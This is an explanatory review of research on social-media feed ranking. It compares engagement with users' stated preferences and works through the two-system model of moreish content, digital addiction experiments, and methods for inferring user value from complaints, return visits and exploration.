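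The researchers collected posts from each participant's own "For You" feed on X and showed them side by side in two unlabelled versions, one in X's order and the other ranked by values. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers ranked the feed by one of their top values at a time. People identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of 564 trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better with some values, such as caring (89.7%), than with others, such as avoiding upsetting people (47.1%).

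In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider correctly identified their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several did so 61.5% of the time. People would average the lower score if they recognized their feed in 23% of trials and guessed in the rest. Most people who want a feed to reflect several values would therefore have trouble telling whether the sliders had worked.

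The audit of X users' values left open how closely people's values match what they want in a feed, and the second experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues helps answer that question. In it, 47 people could move all 19 sliders after answering the questionnaire about their values. The average correlation between their values and their slider settings was 0.39. The two are clearly related, but a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in people's settings unexplained. Answering the questionnaire first may also have encouraged people to set the sliders to match. The experiments don't show whether ranking by values makes anyone more satisfied, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not ask which feed people preferred.

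### Curating the news for an invented person

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had people build a feed by hand. They first surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts in each set were low-quality, such as conspiracy theories and highly partisan stories.

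The researchers counted a gap if someone interacted with a kind of low-quality post after scrolling and then gave that kind no more than one coin. Of the 38 eligible people who took the survey, 34 had a gap. This definition is broad, because someone who tapped three of the eight posts at random would hit at least one low-quality post 93% of the time, and with ten coins for eight posts, many posts will get one coin or none.

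Twenty of the people with a gap went on to an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and curated a feed for that person from 15 posts. Most put accurate and trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds resembled a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement less than random orderings did, with an effect size of 0.67 standard deviations.

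Two participants deliberately tried to keep the invented user on the site, as a company might. Another two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and they produced rankings close to the engagement ranking. A stated preference for accuracy is therefore not enough to find accurate posts. A platform could ask users for their preference and use a quality score to find posts that match it.

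Kim and colleagues also found that participants included about as many views from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed did, which they take as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. In the 2023 Twitter audit, by contrast, ranking by users' answers gave them fewer political tweets from the other side. The questions may explain the difference. Twitter users said what they wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues' participants decided what someone else ought to see, and people may choose more balance for others than for themselves. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the invented user wouldn't get only one kind of content.

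### Six months with a re-ranked feed

Field experiments can test whether people keep using a re-ranked feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from credible sources, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

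None of the five rankings ordered posts by what individual users said they wanted. The last came closest, using a language model to judge whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. The experiment therefore tests rankings that researchers considered good for society, and it is useful here mainly as evidence of how use and satisfaction change when a feed is ranked by something other than engagement.

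Averaged over the five alternatives, active use rose by about 19 seconds a day on X and fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so some of the changes could reflect people switching to or from their phones. The results still suggest that a ranking can focus less on engagement without greatly reducing use.

The alternatives also reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, but an index of users' positive experiences fell slightly, which the paper's abstract describes as a rise in negative ones. The researchers found no effect on well-being. A ranking can therefore improve an outcome its designers chose while users report a slightly worse experience.

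Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the satisfaction analysis covers only those who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. It therefore leaves out anyone who disliked the new feed and removed the extension within days, although Stray and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, in January 2025.

### Better off, or only in agreement with themselves

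Supporters of stated preferences point out that people rate the resulting recommendations more highly. Sceptics reply that people may only be repeating the preferences they already stated. For example, a woman who says she wants serious news and gets it may then say it was good for her simply because she had said she wanted it.

The sceptics' explanation fits the curation study well. Kim and colleagues reported that participants were more satisfied with the feeds they had curated than with the engagement feed, but based this on interview remarks and reported no ratings. Participants had just spent much of an hour on their feeds, explaining each choice aloud to a researcher, so it is not surprising that they preferred them. They had also made the feeds for an invented user, so the study could not measure the intended user's satisfaction.

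This explanation fits the experiment with ideal recommendations less easily. People in the main experiment never said what they would ideally read, so they had no earlier statement about their ideals to stay consistent with. The model inferred their ideals from other answers, using data from a different group of people. Participants also said they enjoyed the ideal article less. If they had only wanted to please the researchers or speak well of a respectable article, they could have said they enjoyed it too.

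A subtler form of the objection remains, because reading the articles hardly changed the difference between the groups' ratings. Before reading, people rated how much the recommendation would make them better off, and the ideal group's average was 0.69 points higher. After reading, they rated how much better off the article had made them, and the ideal group's average was 0.71 points higher. People may have predicted the article's value accurately from the post. Or they may have believed all along that financial advice is good for you and gossip isn't, and given the same rating whether or not they learned anything.

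Khambatta and colleagues treat willingness to pay and the intention to return as signs of a benefit to companies. Both come from questionnaire answers; nobody paid, and there was no service to return to. At Meta, people's answers about returning did help predict who came back the next day. But the only choice participants actually made in Khambatta's experiment was whether to take the recommendation, and they took the ideal one less often.

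Evidence of real consequences would be more convincing. Researchers could check whether people who read the finance tips had saved more a month later. They could also give people each feed for several weeks, then see which one they kept when switching was easy, or paid a small sum to keep, though habit could still influence the choice. The six-month experiment shows that a browser extension can change feeds for long enough to run such a test.

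Another argument for stated preferences is that a person's considered view is the best available guide to her own good. Kim and colleagues accept that people's "true" preferences may be impossible to establish, but argue that answers given with time to reflect come closer to them than behaviour does. The movie experiment offers limited support for this, since it found that hurried people were influenced by a name that had no bearing on the movie, which most of them would presumably call a mistake. But unhurried answers may contain errors too, and the effect in choices did not appear in the second sample.

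Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that replacing behaviour with stated preferences "is not a solution", because people often cannot explain their preferences. Someone may know that she prefers one plate of nachos to another without knowing why. This objection is stronger against sliders than against ratings of particular posts. Rating a post requires only a verdict, but a person who sets 19 sliders has to know which principles lie behind her verdicts and predict how they will affect her feed. People's difficulty in recognizing feeds with several sliders is consistent with this.

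Morewedge and colleagues would rank by both behaviour and self-reports, along with clues such as what people search for and how quickly they interact. This would sacrifice some clicks without ranking entirely by ideals. The experiment with ideal recommendations compared only the two extremes, so it can't show how much weight a platform should give to ideals. A mixture might keep most of the clicks and most of the feeling of being better off, or it might recommend articles that are neither very enjoyable nor very useful.

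## The model of a user with two sets of preferences

Someone can be glad she watched the first ten videos of an evening and regret the next ten, even if all twenty are equally good. Most experiments with stated preferences asked people which items they wanted, but not when they wanted to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which stopping is the main difficulty.

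The model's opening example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl because the guest obviously likes chips, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. Facebook's Chris Cox made much the same point about doughnuts.

The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it can make them worse off because it observes how long they stay and not whether they are glad they stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues, who published the paper in *Management Science* in 2023, did not fit their theoretical model to data from any platform. They thank YouTube's Cristos Goodrow for his feedback.

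### Two decision-makers in one user

The user sees one item after another. Two systems control her behavior. System 1 is impulsive, while system 2 is reflective and plans ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one without deciding whether to continue. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays or leaves.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that an item makes system 1 go on to the next one ("moreishness") |
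| q | Probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more ("span") |
| v | Average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more |
| W | Value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes |

A session has two parts. The first lasts until system 2 is satisfied, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item, so it averages 1/(1 − q) items. If that probability is one in ten, the average is ten items. Each item is worth v to the user and takes time worth W, so the first part has an average net value of (v − W)/(1 − q).

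In the second part, system 2 has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. She watches one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on. The sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p), and each extra item costs her W. Her expected utility S and session length T are therefore:

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

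System 2 also decides whether she opens the app, based on what usually happens when she does. If S would be negative, she stays away, and both S and T are zero. If a visit is worth starting, it is worth continuing until system 2 has had enough, because the model has no memory. As long as system 2 still wants more, her prospects after fifty items are the same as at the start.

### Longer sessions for opposite reasons

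Suppose W is 1 and v is 2, so each item she wants leaves her one unit better off.

| Span q | Moreishness p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length T | Utility S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | above 10/11 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform can double the average session from 10 items to 20 in two ways. Raising the span to 0.95 doubles the user's utility, while raising moreishness to 10/11 reduces it to zero. An engineer who looks at average session length sees the same improvement in both cases.

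Even the full record of session lengths wouldn't show how much a feed is worth to the user, because swapping p and q changes neither T nor the probability of any session length. If v = 3, sessions average 14 items both on a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 and on one with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, but the first feed is worth 16 to the user and the second is worth 1.

The table also shows how a user can quit suddenly. As the platform makes its content more moreish, her sessions grow from 10 items to 14 to 20, and then she stops coming, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. This is because, as long as she gains anything from a visit, the platform can make the content slightly more moreish and she will stay longer and still come back.

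### When moreish content is also better

Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose q stays at 0.9 but value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Her utility is then 10 + 4p − p/(1 − p).

| Moreishness p | Session length T | Utility S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 10 |
| about 0.93 | about 24 | 0 |

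Utility peaks at p = 0.5, where the value gained from a small increase in moreishness equals the value lost to unwanted items. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.93, where the user gains nothing and is about to quit.

Up to p = 0.5, session length and user happiness increase together. A company that checked its engagement metric against a survey in that range would find that they agreed, and might stop running the survey. If it then kept raising engagement, it would not notice when it passed the point where the two diverge.

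### The content manifold

A platform can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses observable features of its content, such as the length, subject and style of videos, and each choice results in some combination of moreishness, span and value. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold, after the mathematical term for a curve or surface. By analogy, junk food and salad lie on different manifolds. Some junk food is healthier than the rest, but a cook who picks whatever people eat most of will do more harm with junk food than with salad.

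Whenever the content with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span but a lower value. The second case can occur without any impulsive viewing. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap, with W = 1 and p = 0. A concise series with v = 3 and q = 0.8 takes her five videos and is worth 10. A drawn-out series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 takes ten videos and is worth 5. A platform that maximizes session length would pick the drawn-out series. Tools against impulsive viewing would not help her, because she chose every video deliberately.

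Engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on how much the user can lose in that case. Suppose p is never above 0.1, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content would give her a session of 10 items. Maximizing engagement then reduces her total by at most about 1.2 units, from the 10 or so she could have had. If p can be as high as 0.9, the limit is more than 19 units, so it no longer rules out her losing all of that value.

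A platform can also move along a manifold by mixing sources, such as science videos and celebrity gossip. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate a mixed feed's p, q and v as the weighted average of its sources'. Suppose both sources have v = 2 and q = 0.9, but science has p = 0 and gossip has p = 0.95. A feed of only gossip would leave the user 9 units worse off, so she would avoid it. A feed that is half gossip adds only about 0.9 unwanted items per session and is still worth 9.1. Most of the harm comes when gossip makes up a large share of the feed. At nearly 96% gossip, she watches ten unwanted items and gains nothing, and this mixture has the longest sessions. A test that raised gossip from 10% to 20% of the feed would find almost no harm, so it would give little warning of the harm at higher shares.

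### What a few survey answers could reveal

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has, rather than to rank every item. This needs far fewer answers than training a model to predict survey responses. In the simplest version, the company checks whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and relies less on engagement if they don't.

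A more precise method is to ask people how they feel about a whole session and compare the answers with its length. The two feeds with identical session lengths and v = 3 give very different results:

| Items in the session | Average utility, q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 | Average utility, q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 38.7 | −5.7 |

On the first feed, a long session usually means that she wanted a lot, while on the second it usually means that she couldn't stop. In general, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if span exceeds moreishness, and eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, that suggests the content is valuable but very moreish.

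The comparison assumes that the sessions differ only by chance. On a real platform, the people who like the platform most may also have longer sessions, which would make long sessions look better than they are. A company could reduce this problem by comparing the same person's short and long sessions.

Ratings of single items would be harder to interpret because, in the model, a video is worth v to a user who still wants more and nothing to one who has had enough. A system that predicts survey responses without accounting for how long the user had been watching might attribute a low rating to the video when the user was ready to stop.

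A platform could also ask people how much they had meant to watch. If a user wanted 10 items and watched 14, the 4 extra items imply that p is 0.8. But a platform shouldn't try to reduce regretted viewing to zero, because users who have quit also have none. And in the example where value rises with moreishness, the user is best off at p = 0.5, where she watches one item too many.

Even without a survey, the number of people who use the platform gives some information about what they value. Suppose half the users have W = 1 and the other half have better alternatives, with W = 1.5, while v = 2 and q = 0.9. When moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, the second group quits. Those who remain watch 14 items instead of 10, so the average session is 40% longer, but total viewing falls by 30%. Users with different alternatives quit at different points, so a platform with millions of users might see a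 gradual decline even though the model predicts that each person quits suddenly. Later researchers have used return visits in a similar way to estimate what people value.

### Autoplay, breaks and the number of choices

Autoplay raises moreishness because the next video starts unless the viewer acts. The size of its effect depends on the content. If autoplay increases viewing of gossip much more than viewing of science videos, a platform might conclude that gossip is more moreish. Viewing that begins with a video embedded in another site is also a clue to moreishness, because system 2 did not get to decide whether to visit.

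An experiment with 76 American Netflix users supports the basic prediction about autoplay. According to *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), people who turned it off watched 21 fewer minutes a day and had sessions 17 minutes shorter. They also paused about 24 seconds longer between videos, which is consistent with giving system 2 time to decide. The time between sessions didn't change, so they apparently didn't make up for shorter sessions by returning sooner.

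The experiment doesn't show that the lost minutes were unwanted. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* also reports that participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) offer a little more evidence in *Don’t Let Netflix Drive the Bus*. They interviewed 20 regular Netflix users and found that the service's features encouraged people to watch more than they had planned.

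Breaks have the opposite effect to autoplay. Few people find a reminder to take a break moreish, and it has little value, so it lowers the feed's average moreishness (p) and value (v). In an invented example with q = 0.9 and W = 1, breaks reduce v from 2 to 1.9. If they also cut p from 0.9 to 0.8, the session shrinks from 19 items to 14 and the user's utility rises from 1 to 5. If p was only 0.1 and falls to 0.09, the session stays at about 10 items and utility drops from 9.9 to 8.9. The reminder therefore helps a user who can't stop but annoys one who is enjoying herself. Because reminders shorten sessions only where content is moreish, the platform can tell which case it is in by checking whether sessions get shorter.

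Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to pages that ask viewers to pick from several suggested videos. The viewer looks through the options and immediately takes any that appeals to system 1. If none does, system 2 decides whether to pick the most valuable option or leave the page. With more options, system 2 has a better selection but is less likely to get to choose. If each option has a 10% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five options and 88% with twenty.

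A platform that chooses the number of options by engagement will therefore often offer too many, but it can also offer too few. In one of their examples, the viewer wants exactly one video, and half of the available videos are slightly better than the rest. If the platform shows one option, she accepts whatever it is. If it shows two, system 1 is more likely to keep her there afterwards, so she takes that risk only for a better video and leaves if neither option is one. The formulas imply that the second option makes her about 8% better off while she watches about 24% less, so a platform that maximized engagement would remove it.

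### Whether system 2 is the true self

In the model, only what system 2 values counts toward the user's utility. Kleinberg and colleagues are open about this choice, and their results depend on it. If each extra item gave the user half a unit of pleasure, and that pleasure counted, her utility with v = 2, q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 would be 8 rather than 6. One can't tell from session lengths how much of that pleasure should count.

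Dividing preferences into bad impulses and good reflection is also too simple, because Twitter users who considered each tweet still wanted to see attacks on their political opponents. A platform that served users' reflective preferences (system 2) would have to decide whether to honor such wishes.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms often need to infer a mental state that behaviour doesn't directly show. They compare a person who clicks mindlessly to a tired radiologist whose diagnosis differs from her considered judgment. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a later test can show that the radiologist was wrong, but no test can show that someone should have gone to bed instead of watching television.

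### Whether people predict their own sessions

In the model, the user doesn't need to know p, q and v, but she must know roughly what a visit is worth to her. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured something close to this in *Digital Addiction* (2021). In 2020 they recorded phone use by about 2,000 American adults, who repeatedly predicted how much time they would spend on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The control group underestimated its use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%.

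An error of 4% changes little in the main example. A user who expected sessions 4% shorter than they were would quit when sessions averaged 20.8 items instead of 20. At that length, each visit would leave her about 0.8 units worse off. A platform that maximized session length would lengthen her sessions to that point, so using it would make her slightly worse off. The 4% is also an average, and some people probably misjudge their use by much more. The researchers had reminded participants of their recent use before asking, so people may be less accurate without a reminder.

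### Whether items and visits are independent

The model assumes that every item is an independent draw from the same pool and that the feed doesn't adapt during a session. Real feeds adapt, and what someone has just watched affects what she wants next. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), which analyzes large-scale records of short-video use, identifies similarity between videos as a primary cause of fatigue. A tenth cooking video in a row is probably worth less to the user than the first, and may also be less tempting to system 1.

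Fixed values of p and q also limit the patterns of session length that the model can produce. When p is above zero, a session becomes more likely to end as it goes on, because system 2 is more likely to have had enough. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the chance of stopping rises from 2% after the first item to nearly 10% late in a long session. But *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming* (2017) reports that 44% of one service's users show "negative aging", meaning their sessions become less likely to end the longer they last. The model could produce this pattern if a person's parameters changed between visits. A user might check one song on Monday and leave the music on all day on Tuesday, so a session that has lasted an hour is probably the Tuesday one and unlikely to end soon.

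Kleinberg and colleagues also tried assuming that each item is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The results are similar, but the user protects herself by planning shorter visits. With v = 2, W = 1 and a 10% fall in value per item, she chooses to watch seven items when p is 0. When p is 0.8, she plans to leave after four but watches an average of four more before she can. When p is 0.9, she plans to leave after one and watches an average of nine more, and if p is slightly higher, she quits.

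Habits are a larger omission, because in the model a visit today has no effect on visits tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Addiction includes both moreishness, which is the pull of one more item, and the increase in later demand that past use causes. Because the model leaves out the effect of past use, it may underestimate how much moreish content harms people over months.

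### Whether the platform means well

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a well-meaning platform to show that good intentions aren't enough. A platform that cared only about advertising revenue, and earned it from every item, would choose the same content. If both platforms learned the true value of p, the well-meaning one would reduce moreishness, whereas the other could bring users as close as possible to quitting.

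In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks whether users can steer a platform that only maximizes engagement. In his model, the user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive system 1 decides how long to continue. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer who distracts her. If the singer keeps her listening for ten songs and calm music for four, she has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time for calm music to bring the platform more engagement.

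With each refusal, the user gives up some enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that the user will do this only if she looks far enough ahead, and otherwise the platform shows her what keeps her longest. She does not have to look nearly as far ahead if she can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that has no other use. This is an argument for buttons such as "not interested", provided the platform acts on them.

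### What fits and what remains untested

People's demand for ways to restrain themselves fits the model well, since someone whose every view reflected what she wanted would have no reason to pay for a limit. Allcott and colleagues let some participants set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them until the end of the experiment. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and participants would have given up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks.

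A user can also watch too much and still be better off with the platform than without it, as at p = 0.8. Allcott and colleagues estimate, using their own economic model, that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied. If that were the share of extra items in the two-system example, p would be about 0.82 and a visit would still be worth about 5.5. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, estimate the resulting loss to American users at about $20 billion a year. They cite estimates that single platforms benefit American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

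Participants differ widely from these averages. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Moreishness therefore depends on the viewer as well as the video, and one setting for autoplay or breaks can't suit everyone.

There is less evidence that people feel better when they watch less. The payments to cut use raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The time limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Both effects are in the direction the model predicts, but the model doesn't predict their size.

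The evidence for the model's most striking prediction, that users quit suddenly, consists of anecdotes about heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts. The model doesn't fit well with the delayed losses that YouTube and Facebook saw from low-quality content, because it assumes that users know from the start what a visit is worth, so they would react immediately. To explain the delay, it would have to assume that users learn slowly from disappointment.

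Nobody appears to have estimated p and q for a real feed, or compared satisfaction with session length as Kleinberg and colleagues propose. The question matters in practice because lawsuits and new laws now target addictive design. Allcott and colleagues write in their brief that some features make people want to allow themselves more use in future and others make them want to restrict it, but that both kinds can increase time spent. This is close to the model's distinction between span and moreishness. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell such features apart.

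Researchers outside the companies could do some of this work. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video platform for experiments, where researchers can change how the next video is recommended while keeping the home feed, the videos and the page design the same. The platform records how many videos people watch in each session. If researchers added a question at the end asking whether people were glad they had spent the time, they could test whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length.

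## Models of inferring value and of how users and creators respond

A platform can't tell from session lengths whether a user valued what she watched, so researchers have looked for other evidence that it has or could collect, such as clicks on a rarely used complaint button, when users return, or what they choose from a deliberately varied page. These methods take users' behaviour and the supply of content as given. Other models describe what happens when users change what they click because they know the system learns from it, and when creators change their videos to suit the ranking.

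### A complaint button as an anchor

Clicking, liking, replying and lingering are all evidence that a person valued a tweet, some stronger than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) estimate how much each action should count, so that engineers don't have to pick the weights by hand. They treat whether the user valued a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no variable and calculate its probability from everything the user did.

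"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" infers whether users value a tweet from how they interact with it. This requires one action whose meaning is already known, called an anchor. The paper uses Twitter's "See less often" button and assumes that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. A like would be a worse anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

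In a hypothetical example, Twitter sends 1,000 notifications picked by its algorithm, and the researchers assume that users value half of them. Users press "See less often" on 50. All 50 must be among the 500 unwanted notifications, so an unwanted notification has a 10% chance of a press.

Users clicked on 400 of the notifications and pressed the button on 24 of those. If users press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't want, 24 presses imply 240 unwanted notifications, so users would have valued only 40% of what they clicked on. A click would then be evidence against value, which is implausible. The 10% rate doesn't apply after a click, because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they complain about it.

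Milli and colleagues correct for this with a second set of notifications, which Twitter sent at random and which they assume nobody valued. If users click on 24% of the random notifications, they should also click on about 120 of the 500 unwanted ones. The other 280 of the 400 clicks, or 70%, were on notifications they valued. Users pressed the button on 24 of those 120 unwanted notifications, so the rate after a click is 20%. The researchers can apply this rate to later actions. If users like 100 of the tweets they clicked on and press the button on one of them, about five of the 100 were unwanted and 95% were valued.

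Milli and colleagues fitted a fuller version to three days of notifications on Twitter. The table shows some of their results with and without the correction. The probability of value is 0.5 before any behaviour is observed.

| What the user did | Probability of value, uncorrected | Probability of value, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
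| Followed a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Liked | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingered for more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, the method can also learn from combinations of actions. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user there from her phone's home screen (0.906), but weaker evidence if she was already in the app when she clicked it (0.641).

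The absolute figures depend on the assumption that users valued half of the notifications, so their order matters more than their levels. The order depends on an assumption about complaints. Once a user has clicked, the model gives an unwanted tweet the same chance of a button press whether or not she also replied. But someone who dislikes a tweet may argue with its author instead of pressing the button. In the example, suppose users reply to 50 tweets and press the button on one of them. If they press it on 20% of the unwanted tweets they reply to, five of the 50 were unwanted, and a reply would look like excellent evidence of value. If they press it on only 4%, 25 were unwanted, which is the same share as the model assumes for all notifications, so a reply would be no evidence of value.

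The high estimates for replies and lingering are doubtful. Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X matched people's values much less closely than likes did, and people linger over things they would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues checked mainly whether the order of their estimates looked reasonable. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' answers about what they value, but report no such comparison.

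### Separating value from impulse by return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), who worked at Meta, infer value from when people return. They build on the two-system model but reject its assumption that a user keeps coming until she suddenly quits. In their model, every session changes how often she returns. A moreish session briefly raises the chance of another visit, while a valuable one raises it for longer.

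They express this with a Hawkes process, a formula in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such formulas for aftershocks. The expected rate of visits at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t − s)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t − s))]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and the sum runs over the times s of her past visits. A session triggers a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through value, and both numbers depend on what she watched. The rates b₁ and b₂ set how fast the two effects fade. The model requires impulse to fade faster, so b₁ is larger than b₂.

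Suppose that a session of celebrity gossip triggers 0.4 visits through impulse and 0.1 through value, and that a session of skiing lessons does the reverse. With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.1 per day, the extra visits arrive as follows:

| Extra visits triggered directly | Gossip | Skiing lessons |
|---|---|---|
| In the first day | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| In the rest of the first week | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| After the first week | 0.05 | 0.20 |
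| In total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A platform that counted all return visits would rate the two sessions equally, and one that counted only next-day returns would rate the gossip higher. Meta's researchers used next-day visits to judge their survey question about returning. Agarwal and colleagues would separate the fast effect from the slow one and rank by the slow effect, which favors the skiing lessons four to one.

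Their main theorem is that, under fairly mild conditions, only one set of values for the two effects fits the pattern of visits, so a platform with enough data could separate the effects without surveying users. In simulations, ranking by the recovered values made users much better off than ranking by engagement. But the researchers generated the simulated visits from their own model, so the simulations show only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

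### When habit brings people back

The theorem separates fast effects from slow ones, but it can't establish that the slow effect is value, because the model assumes this. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with her experience of the platform.

The phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that the omission is serious. In the three weeks after the payments to cut use ended, the lasting effect on participants' habits shrank by only a little over a third, whereas the slow effect in the skiing example shrinks by almost 90% over the same time. If the experiment's average is roughly right, habit fades much too slowly for the model to classify it as impulse, so a platform using the method would count it as value.

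Habits aren't necessarily bad. Someone may read the news every morning out of habit and be glad of it. A person who knew that watching tonight would make her watch more next month might also accept that, and her later visits would then result from her own decision. But Allcott and colleagues found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their own problems with self-control. If so, many return visits result from habits that people didn't decide to form.

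The experiment also offers some direct evidence that people can return less often and be better off. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, participants with payments or time limits reported that they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones, or to use them to procrastinate or escape anxiety. Participants knew they were supposed to be cutting down, so their self-reports may be too favorable. Still, a measure based on return visits would have counted this change as a loss.

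Fewer visits are also hard to interpret because users can tire of good recommendations. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user who visits more often when recommendations are good and less often when they are poor, but who also loses interest after long use. A fall in visits could then mean that the videos were bad, or that they were good and she watched too many. A platform should replace bad videos, but if the videos were good, it might only need to suggest a break.

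Return visits are probably better evidence of value than clicks, because a misleading headline can get someone to click but is less likely to bring them back a month later. But return visits can also come from a habit the person would rather not have, so a platform can't infer from them what the person values on reflection unless it has some other way to identify unwelcome habits.

### Finding the few who want something else

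Engagement can also mislead when nobody acts on impulse and every user picks what she likes best, because a click doesn't record how much she likes it. A video she finds mildly pleasant and one she will remember for years each count as one view.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 1,000 new users and room for two videos on the page. Everyone gets one unit of value from watching a popular video. A hundred users love astronomy and would get ten units from an astronomy video, while the other 900 would never watch one. The platform doesn't know which users love astronomy. If it shows two popular videos, 85% of users watch one of them. If it shows one popular video and one astronomy video, 80% of the 900 watch the popular video and 95% of the astronomy lovers watch the astronomy video.

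| What the platform shows | Views | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|
| First visit: two popular videos | 850 | 850 |
| First visit: one of each | 815 | 1,670 |
| Later visits, after showing one of each | about 860 | about 1,670 |

A platform that maximizes views one visit at a time will always show two popular videos, because they get 850 views, while one popular video and one astronomy video get 815. It will never identify the astronomy lovers, and its users will get about half the value they could have had. If it shows one video of each kind on the first visit, it loses 4% of its views but identifies 95 of the 100 astronomy lovers. It can then show them astronomy and show everyone else popular videos. This produces about ten more views per visit than showing everyone popular videos, so the platform makes up the loss after four more visits.

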